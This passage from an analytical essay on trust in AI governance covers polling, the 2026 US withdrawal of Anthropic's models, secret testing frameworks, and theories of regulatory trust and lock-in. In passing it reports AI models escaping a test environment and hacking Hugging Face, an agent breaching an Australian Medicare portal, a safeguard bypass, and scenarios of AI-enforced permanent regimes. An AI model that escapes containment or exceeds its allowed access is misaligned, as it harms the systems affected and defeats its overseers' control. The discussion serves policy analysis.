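Support for AI safety remains high even when poll questions mention some drawbacks. In Fathom's polling, 87 per cent thought it important to hold companies accountable for harm even if this exposed them to lawsuits, and 86 per cent thought it important to have standards that outsiders could verify even if this slowed innovation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, which surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, found that they preferred rules even at the risk of losing America's lead in AI.

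In Fathom's survey, 83 per cent supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understand the risks better. But only 47 per cent supported international cooperation, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), and this fell to 34 per cent when it would require the United States to cede control. This is the clearest sign in these polls that distrust limits which rules people will accept. Americans seem willing to fall behind under their own rules, but much less willing to let other countries help decide those rules, as a pause by treaty would require.

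Support for a strict rule also depends on the alternative. In AI Policy Institute polling, 57 per cent wanted to ban a local data centre that would operate without any AI rules, but support for a ban fell to 38 per cent when the data centre would have compulsory safeguards. Asked to choose between compulsory standards and an outright ban, 66 per cent of voters polled by the institute preferred the standards and 21 per cent preferred the ban. The large majorities for slowing or stopping AI development might also shrink if people could choose a licensing system they thought would work.

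These surveys have weaknesses as tests of what people would accept. Fathom questioned the same people in stages, so some may have stuck to their first answer to be consistent. Most of the drawbacks the surveys mentioned would also fall on companies or on the country as a whole, although Fathom mentioned higher costs for taxpayers too. A long pause in AI research could do ordinary people considerable harm. When Navigator asked what made people most hopeful about AI, half chose its effect on health and science, including new treatments, and a pause might delay some of these. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group that a rule would postpone a treatment by two years, tell another group nothing about a delay, and compare the two groups' support for the rule. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did not do this, since none of its proposals came with a stated drawback.

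Persuasion can change public opinion on AI regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), an experiment with 2,142 Americans, found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating AI. The messages did not need to increase trust in companies or reduce trust in the government to have this effect. An AI company that wanted to weaken a rule could advertise its medical discoveries without mentioning the regulator.

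Even firm support may not keep a costly rule in place if voters care more about other things. In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on tripled from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026. That was the fastest rise of any issue, but 61 per cent named inflation and the cost of living. A politician might lose few votes by quietly relaxing a limit on AI training, especially if voters had come to blame the limit for slow growth or high prices.

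## Governments and AI laboratories in 2026

In 2026 the US government and the leading AI companies tried to set up voluntary checks on new models while openly doubting each other. President Trump ordered the checks on 2 June. In October, Conner listed basic questions that outsiders still could not answer, including which models the checks cover and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

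### The June order

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a framework with AI developers within 60 days. A developer could ask whether a model it was working on counted as a "covered frontier model". If so, it could let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The government would have to protect the company's secrets. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

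Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that relations between the administration and Anthropic broke down earlier in the year, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by putting Anthropic on a national security blacklist. It also made an informal request about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that the company could in theory have ignored the request, and that the government's only leverage was the threat of an even worse relationship.

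### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending their own systems. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with US officials for weeks, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

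Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

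Lutnick's stated reason for the export controls was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. A report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards triggered the controls. Officials also said they had lost confidence in Anthropic. One told FOX Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company's handling of the problem had created a lack of trust. Officials regarded the release as the first test of the new order and thought Anthropic had brushed off their concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had phoned without giving details and asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. These accounts come from unnamed people on both sides, so they are weak evidence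 about who behaved badly, but they show how little the two sides trusted each other.

The technical disagreement is easier to check. Officials told FOX Business that the bypass opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anyone with the report and access to those models could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Lutnick's own department, found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts thought better of Fable 5 than the withdrawal order suggests. But Lutnick may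 have had intelligence about foreign users that neither Anthropic nor the testers had seen.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power in a 2018 export control law that, according to an expert Reuters consulted, the department had never used. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Other experts pointed out that customers use AI models remotely, and that export rules do not cover remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog likewise concluded that the rules fit the case poorly. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to rule.

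On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Both models were available again on 1 July. Anthropic had trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so.

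This is a clear case of a company obeying a rule while distrusting the rule-maker, so it counts against the strong version of the claim. But the rule was extremely easy to enforce, because any of Anthropic's hundreds of millions of users could have told officials if Fable 5 was still running, whereas a secret training run has no customers who would notice whether it had stopped.

### OpenAI's limited release

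OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before it launched the model on 26 June. It expected that it might have to stagger the release, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said it had agreed to the government's request because this seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks.

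The government approved the wide release, which came on 9 July after a 13-day delay. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the preceding weeks as a "collaborative back and forth" with officials. The delay was a short sacrifice, like the pauses in work on recombinant DNA and bird flu, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a request to shelve a model for a year.

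### An unpublished framework

The government finished the voluntary framework on 31 July and went through it with invited companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models (those whose files the developer does not release) if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the company has to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it securely and log everyone who uses it.

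Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions. Early versions may behave differently from the product customers get, but testing only late ones leaves out much of the research that could be dangerous. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped from a closed testing environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A review shortly before release could come too late to prevent such an accident.

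Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, requested the seven-page framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out its case. In September Protect Democracy narrowed the request to four subjects, including the text of the framework, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

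The government withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the exact cyber tests could help attackers and would let companies train their models to pass. Disclosing which law the government was relying on seems less likely to help attackers.

### What coercion and secrecy did to cooperation

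Both companies continued to cooperate after June. Anthropic offered the government more than before, including earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, prompt warnings about serious bypasses and computing power for government research.

The companies' reasons for cooperating can only be inferred. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every developer, which makes the framework voluntary in name only. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which fits his argument. But some cooperation came before the threat. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration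 asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI was working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models, and Anthropic had been doing joint testing with the government for nearly two years. Every similar company faced the threat, so it is impossible to tell how much cooperation the threat added.

Coercion may discourage companies from volunteering information more than it discourages them from complying with requests. Suppose a company discovers a flaw in its model's safeguards and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an outsider will find it too. If that happens, the government will order the company to withdraw the model, at a cost of 100, so the expected cost of staying silent is 20. If the company thinks that reporting the flaw itself carries a 10 per cent chance of a withdrawal order, the expected cost of reporting is only 10, and it reports. But suppose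 it has just watched a competitor lose a model over a flaw that seemed trivial, and now puts that chance at 30 per cent. The expected cost of reporting rises to 30, and the company stays silent.

The government could get the company to report flaws again by adding a penalty of 100 for concealment, which would raise the expected cost of silence to 40. It could also promise leniency for flaws that companies report themselves. Either approach requires companies to know roughly what officials will do with a report. Nobody has shown that any company has hidden a flaw because of what happened in June, but such concealment would be hard to detect.

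Anthropic's remedy is a common scale for the severity of a bypass, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much more the bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much skill it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The scale could be useful even if a government disagreed with a score, because the argument would be about a particular number rather than whether the company was reckless. According to Capacity, Anthropic and OpenAI both want the government to replace case-by-case decisions with a formal process.

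Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government treats companies equally. OpenAI had to limit a model before its release, while Anthropic had to withdraw two that customers were already using. The difference could be because officials learned of the bypass late, because Anthropic handled it badly, or because the administration dislikes the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that outsiders could hardly tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush Anthropic. Published criteria would have made that easier. Conner goes further with a hypothetical in which a president gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, or one that another administration would have taken.

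### Whether the laboratories have earned trust

The Australian government also had reasons to doubt the companies. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

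An outside investigator with access to the portal's records could check what the agent did there. Establishing when OpenAI's staff first knew about the breach would be harder, because the evidence would be in the company's files. The date matters because failures of competence and honesty call for different remedies. If staff found out in September, OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but if they found out in June, the company did not tell a foreign government about the breach for about three months.

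Outsiders could check more of the Hugging Face incident because Hugging Face investigated it too. OpenAI announced the breach in late July, and Hugging Face soon published an analysis in which it counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between 9 and 13 July. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). These disclosures are some evidence of candour, but outsiders cannot tell from them how many other incidents, if any, a company missed or left out.

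OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models keep testing whether the barriers hold. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public.

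Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for nearly all of this. They could not confirm the pause by measuring electricity use, because the same chips could have been serving customers or running smaller experiments. An inspector could test the 35-second claim by ordering a halt without warning and timing it, but only if OpenAI granted access. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These could help outsiders a good deal, because a specific step in an argument is easier to challenge than a general assurance. But critics would need to see the evidence as well as the argument.

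Anthropic gave outsiders more to examine when METR reviewed part of its risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) also gave low risk as its best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

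Readers can follow METR's reasoning but cannot check the withheld examples, which made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic let a critic see material that made it look worse, as an honest company would, but the public version had left readers with too favourable an impression. METR's agreement that the risk is low will go out of date, because it rested mainly on the models' limited capability, and models are becoming more capable.

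On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

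Customers can see whether Anthropic releases a new model, so the release pause is easy to check. The training delay and the 14-day wait are much harder to check because they take place inside the company, where continuing smaller-scale research would keep some of its computers busy. The delay may also matter little for safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That figure comes from a model of AI progress, so it is less certain than the announcement. Still, a company that gives up six weeks without any guarantee that its competitors will do the same gives them a little evidence of good faith, though they can't verify it.

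### Trust between states

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also caused uncertainty among American allies, who lost a tool for cyberdefence. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undercuts global safety and governance. This is a commentator's assessment, and it may be too early to measure the effect, but a state that has just lost access to American models without warning has an obvious reason to hesitate before relying on American promises about AI.

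On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

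Disclosure and independent checks are the parts of the compact that could reduce the need for trust. If OpenAI had been required to disclose incidents, Australia might have learned about the Medicare breach in June, provided OpenAI knew about it then. The compact is still a proposal, and its value as verification will depend on who appoints the checkers, whether they can enter a laboratory and what happens when a government turns them away. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Other states may be slower to accept checks that Britain has not yet written into its own law.

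China's Ministry of Commerce took a more defensive approach on 16 October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would also exempt already public technology and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

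The draft is in one respect gentler than Lutnick's order of 12 June, which stopped foreigners from using two models even remotely, but it gives other countries almost no means of verification. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Beijing can learn from the registrations what is leaving China, but Washington can't learn from them what a Chinese laboratory is training at home. American export controls give Beijing just as little information about laboratories in California.

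In a small example of checking across borders, Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release. This meant a foreign government did not have to rely entirely on the company's word about an American model. But Anthropic took part voluntarily, Britain is an American ally, and the model was about to go on sale. A check on dangerous research between the United States and China would have to work without any of these advantages.

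## When trust matters most: new rules and decisions that cannot be undone

Trust may matter more during a transition to a new authority and under lock-in, when a decision can't be undone. A new regulator has to ask for obedience before people have evidence of how it behaves. An authority that makes a permanent decision asks people to accept something they can't correct if it goes wrong, whatever evidence they have by then.

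### Why a new regulator depends on goodwill

A regulator in its first year has no track record, so researchers can't tell whether it will keep their secrets or treat small companies the same as large ones. Its inspectors are still learning where to look, and no court has yet upheld its fines. In the earlier inequality pF + D ≥ b, the chance of detection (p) and the penalty (F) are therefore both uncertain, and compliance depends more on D, the felt duty to obey. But there is little basis for that duty either, because nobody has yet seen whether the regulator is fair.

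The regulator also needs the people it regulates to help it learn which experiments are dangerous, what a suspicious training log looks like and who in a company makes the decisions. Inspectors could learn much of this in a few weeks from a cooperative laboratory, but could spend a year working it out if the laboratory is hostile. Early goodwill therefore helps the regulator learn to detect later violations by people who are unwilling to obey.

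Governments can reduce this dependence by hiring inspectors from an agency with a good reputation, letting existing courts hear appeals and starting with rules that are easy to check. The withdrawal order that Anthropic obeyed in June 2026 relied on an untested power, but any customer could have noticed if the company had disobeyed. Governments cannot start with easily checked rules when they regulate small, hidden experiments.

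### How easily trust is lost

A new regulator has little room for mistakes if trust is easier to lose than to gain. The psychologist Paul Slovic provided the best-known evidence that it is in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). Participants imagined a large nuclear power plant in their community and rated how much various news events would change their trust in its management. Bad news had a much greater effect than good news, perhaps partly because an accident or a lie is a definite event, whereas a year without accidents attracts little attention. The only good news that made much difference was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would have legal authority to close the plant, which gave people control over its managers.

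Later studies found the same asymmetry in other settings. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found it in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. Liang (2026), in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, ran an experiment with 1,973 people in China. Some read about a street seller who changed his frying oil every day, others about a restaurant manager who kept using old oil, and the rest read neither. The good story raised trust by 0.23 standard deviations and the bad one lowered it by 0.43. If such effects added up, about two good stories would make up for one bad one. However, Liang measured trust in people generally, which may behave differently from trust in a regulator.

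The asymmetry doesn't appear everywhere. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had Chinese students choose between a safe 10 yuan and a gamble on an anonymous partner, who was really a computer program. The partner could split 30 yuan equally or keep 22. An unfair split reduced students' willingness to gamble again by more than a fair split increased it, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The asymmetry was absent when students believed a lottery decided the split. In a second experiment, where students received a description instead of first-hand experience, good and bad information had about equal effects. This might mean an unfair inspection damages trust more inside the inspected company than among people who read about it. But participants in the nuclear and frying-oil studies also only read about events, so the type of information can't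 be the whole explanation.

Cvetkovich and colleagues found in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) that people's reactions to news about nuclear power and the food supply depended partly on how much they already trusted those industries. An established regulator may therefore survive a scandal that would ruin a new one, unless the new one inherits some trust from the government that created it.

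Bad news could change trust more than good news even if people judged the evidence without bias. Suppose they know only a regulator's record and use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from past cases. After n decisions, s of them betrayals, the estimated chance that the next will be a betrayal is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For a regulator with 48 honest decisions and no betrayals, that chance is 2 per cent. Another honest decision barely lowers it, but a betrayal nearly doubles it, to 3.9 per cent. For a regulator with no record, the estimate starts at 50 per cent and the first decision moves it to either 33 or 67 per cent, so good and bad news change it equally, by about 17 percentage points. If people learn in roughly this way, a new regulator can win trust quickly as well as lose it, and should let outsiders see how it handles its first cases.

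### A model of trust and controversy

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, use a mathematical model to work out when lost trust recovers. The model is about public trust in AI systems that help governments make decisions, for example on welfare, so applying it to a regulator of AI research is an extension. Each person's trust, T, changes from one period to the next as follows:

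next T = a × (average trust of the people they listen to) + (1 − a) × (their initial trust) + b × S

Here a is how easily other people influence them, S is how much controversy they perceive, and b is a negative number for how strongly controversy reduces their trust. Controversy has its own equations:

next S = μ + next H

next H = γH + αT + βS

The constant μ is a background level of controversy, and H is the memory of earlier events. The coefficient γ is the share of that memory that survives each period, and β is how strongly one controversy leads to more. The coefficient α is how strongly trust adds to later controversy, on the theory that systems people rely on attract more attention. Lai and colleagues describe this as a modelling choice, not an established fact.

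Trust recovers from a shock if

ρ(J) < 1

J is a matrix, or table of numbers, that describes how a change in trust or memory in one period affects both in the next. Its spectral radius, ρ, is roughly the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each period. In the simulations this factor was close to β + γ, so the condition was approximately β + γ < 1. With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the effect of a scandal shrinks by about a tenth each period and halves every six or seven. If β rises above about 0.5, the effect grows, because each controversy sets off more new controversy than people forget.

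The recovery condition does not include initial trust, so a popular institution can be fragile and an unpopular one stable. This is mildly encouraging for a new regulator that starts with little trust. Its managers might do better to stop one dispute from causing the next, for instance by correcting errors quickly, than to campaign for approval. But stability does not make an institution legitimate, and Lai and colleagues point out that a controversy can also fade because people with a genuine grievance give up.

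The model simulates five to ten people, and nobody has fitted it to data. It assumes that who influences whom, the background level of controversy and all the coefficients stay constant, though the researchers partly relax the assumption about controversy. It also has no tipping points. These assumptions are least believable in a transition, when new officials, lobbyists and journalists are likely to change how people react. The model is more useful for separating the level of trust from its resilience than for predicting what would happen to a particular regulator.

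### How early choices become hard to reverse

Lock-in can happen without anyone planning it. In a path-dependent process, each step in one direction makes it harder to change course. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the second draw rises from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds 80 red balls and 20 black ones, another draw changes the chance of red by less than one percentage point. The early draws largely determine the final mixture, even though nobody could have predicted it and red was no better than black.

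Rules on AI research could develop in a similar way. Suppose a government requires a licence for training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power. Companies plan their data centres around the threshold, officials train to measure it and other countries copy it. Five years later there may be a much better measure of danger, but everyone who invested in the old one has a reason to oppose switching. Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this, partly because people design institutions to resist change and partly because those in power can use it to gain more. The second reason is more worrying for trust, because a regulator slightly too close to one company could write rules that favour it, and the company would then have more money to spend on influencing the regulator.

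*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies path dependence to AI and argues that a few powerful decision-makers, under little regulation, can redirect the technology's development. Path dependence still allows change. Margaret Levi, whom Pierson quotes, compares it to climbing a tree. A climber can move to another branch but usually continues along the one where they started.

Waiting for better information would avoid some bad early choices, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, showed in 1980 that it also makes a technology harder to control. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a society can control a technology fairly easily at first but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. The inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology,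 which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the "pacing problem", shortens the time available for early control.

Collingridge's dilemma implies that rules depend most on trust early in a technology's development, when control is easiest. Early rules require researchers to give up work because of a danger that nobody can yet demonstrate, so researchers have to trust the people who judge the danger. Later, more evidence may be available to persuade them, but the regulator needs power over an established industry. Some dangerous research may never reach that later stage, because the first clear evidence of harm could be the catastrophe itself.

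*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that the dilemma's tension between knowledge and control varies from issue to issue. Within AI, a government that discovers a problem late can still switch off a large data centre, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. His remedies included keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing systems whose performance does not depend on getting everything right.

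### Why people accept losing

Political scientists call people's willingness to accept decisions that went against them "losers' consent." Christopher Anderson and several co-authors argue in *Losers' Consent* (2005) that democracy depends heavily on this willingness, since the winners have little reason to object. In surveys, people who voted for losing parties are regularly less satisfied with democracy than those who voted for the winners. In an earlier study of eleven European democracies, Anderson and Christine Guillory found that this gap was smaller where the losing side kept more influence over policy.

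Another political scientist, Adam Przeworski, suggests that losers obey because they expect a reasonable chance of winning later. A permanent decision removes that chance. A company that loses a dispute over a two-year licensing rule can gather evidence and try again, but a researcher whose field is banned forever can only comply, leave or cheat. Fair procedure alone would then have to persuade the losers to consent. Tyler believes that procedure matters more than results, but much of his evidence concerns everyday dealings with police and courts, where losing rarely means giving up one's career.

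Permissive decisions can create permanent losers too. If a government allows a company to publish a dangerous model, people who opposed the release can't get it reversed later, because the files are already public.

Some people lose out from decisions they had no say in. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) argues that the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and a few Asian economies dominate the design of rules for advanced AI, with little African input, and that such arrangements are hard to reverse once established. The research on elections offers limited guidance here because the people it covers had a vote. But the finding about influence suggests that African governments would accept these rules more readily if they had some power over later revisions.

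### Institutions that could last far longer

Most institutions eventually change, even when their founders try to prevent it. Leaders die, successors reinterpret their instructions, soldiers refuse orders and outsiders invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. An institution could store a detailed record of its goals in many digital copies and use error correction to keep them identical. AI systems could apply those goals to new cases, and if a system drifted, the institution could use an earlier copy to restore it. AI police and soldiers could prevent revolts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if it also became strong enough to resist every outside rival.

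Their argument is about what is technically possible, not what is likely. It requires an institution with no serious rivals and AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them, which developers can't yet guarantee. Holden Karnofsky, who supports the general idea and has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post that came before the longer paper and relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. But even a regime that lasted only a hundred years would outlive nearly everyone who had agreed to it.

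Bostrom and colleagues describe one way this could start. Automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite, and its members could then take a larger share of the country's wealth. The researchers also imagine a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost any agreement. People might then consent to a permanent arrangement, and even trust the authority behind it, only because a machine had persuaded them. The researchers suggest that consent might count only if the person had their own qualified AI adviser.

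Bostrom and colleagues propose several policy aims for a world approaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Governments should be able to decide quickly and adapt laws and norms to new circumstances, while preserving enough continuity to stop wealth and power from becoming needlessly concentrated. If a failure of international coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe, someone should be able to stabilise the situation in time, perhaps through intensive global surveillance or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge.

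These aims can conflict. A government that can change its constitution quickly can respond to an emergency, but it can also abolish the courts that would correct its mistakes. A surveillance system that prevents a catastrophe might be impossible to remove afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues propose slowing AI development so that ordinary decision-making can keep up, which would partly ease the conflict.

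### How much doubt a permanent decision allows

An invented example shows how much more trust a permanent decision requires. Suppose an authority brings people a gain of G if it is faithful and a loss of L if it betrays them, and they get nothing if they reject it. If the chance of betrayal is q, accepting the authority is worth (1 − q)G − qL. They should therefore accept if

q ≤ G / (G + L)

For a decision that people can reverse, let G = 1 and L = 1. They can then accept the authority even if the chance of betrayal is 50 per cent. For a decision they can't reverse, a betrayal might continue for decades, so let L = 50 and keep G = 1. The highest acceptable chance of betrayal is then 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

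Laplace's rule can convert these limits into the number of honest decisions a regulator needs on its record. A regulator with no record has an estimated 50 per cent chance of betrayal, just low enough for the reversible decision. To lower the estimate to 1/51, as the permanent decision requires, it would need 49 honest decisions in a row. Lock-in is therefore especially dangerous during a transition, because a permanent decision requires a long record of honesty that a new authority has not had time to build.

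Even 49 honest decisions might not be enough to show that an authority can be trusted, because one that intended to abuse its power would have good reason to behave well until the decision that mattered. A regulator's handling of routine licences is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with permanent control over all advanced AI.

But rejecting the authority may also be dangerous, because the result of leaving risky AI research uncontrolled could be just as permanent. If rejecting it brings an expected loss of R, the limit becomes q ≤ (G + R)/(G + L). With R = 10, the limit rises from 2 per cent to about 22 per cent. People who fear uncontrolled AI will therefore accept an authority that others reject, even when both have the same opinion of its honesty. Someone could also exploit that fear by exaggerating R to make a doubtful authority look acceptable.

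### Before or after lock-in

Some people think trust matters most after lock-in, because everyone then depends on the authority. Citizens can't vote it out, companies can't move away from a worldwide system, and no court can overturn its decisions. In Hirschman's terms, people have lost exit, and voice works only if the authority chooses to listen, so its character may be their only protection.

The opposing argument is that trust matters most before a regime is locked in, because once it is locked in and can watch everyone, it no longer needs people's approval. Until then, researchers can refuse to hand over their methods, states can stay out of a treaty, and voters can reject the politicians who propose it.

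The first argument is about trustworthiness rather than trust. After lock-in, it matters a great deal whether the authority is competent, honest and reliable, but people's belief that it has these qualities may change very little, because willingness to depend on an authority affects few decisions once people have no choice. A population that trusted abusive rulers would still suffer the abuse, and might be slower to notice it.

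The second argument is right about trust only if the regime can compel obedience. The Varosia tax experiment suggests that power can replace a good deal of trust, but human enforcers can stop cooperating. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and many more informants, and the regime looked permanent to many people who lived under it. Yet it collapsed within months, after security forces in Leipzig let a huge demonstration go ahead. Loyal AI enforcers of the kind Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would remove this weakness, but no government has them, so nobody has tested whether a regime could keep control without human support.

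Lock-in can also happen without a powerful ruler. For example, a treaty may be almost impossible to amend but have no inspectors. People who distrust it could evade it for as long as it lasts, so trust would matter as much after the decision as before. The same applies to a permanent ban on small experiments if the regulator has to rely on researchers to report their colleagues.

For the powerful kind of lock-in, though, the second argument seems stronger. People's trust or distrust can affect the outcome mainly while they can still refuse. That is also the time to find out whether the authority deserves trust, because finding out later may not help.

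### Sunset clauses, stages and reviews

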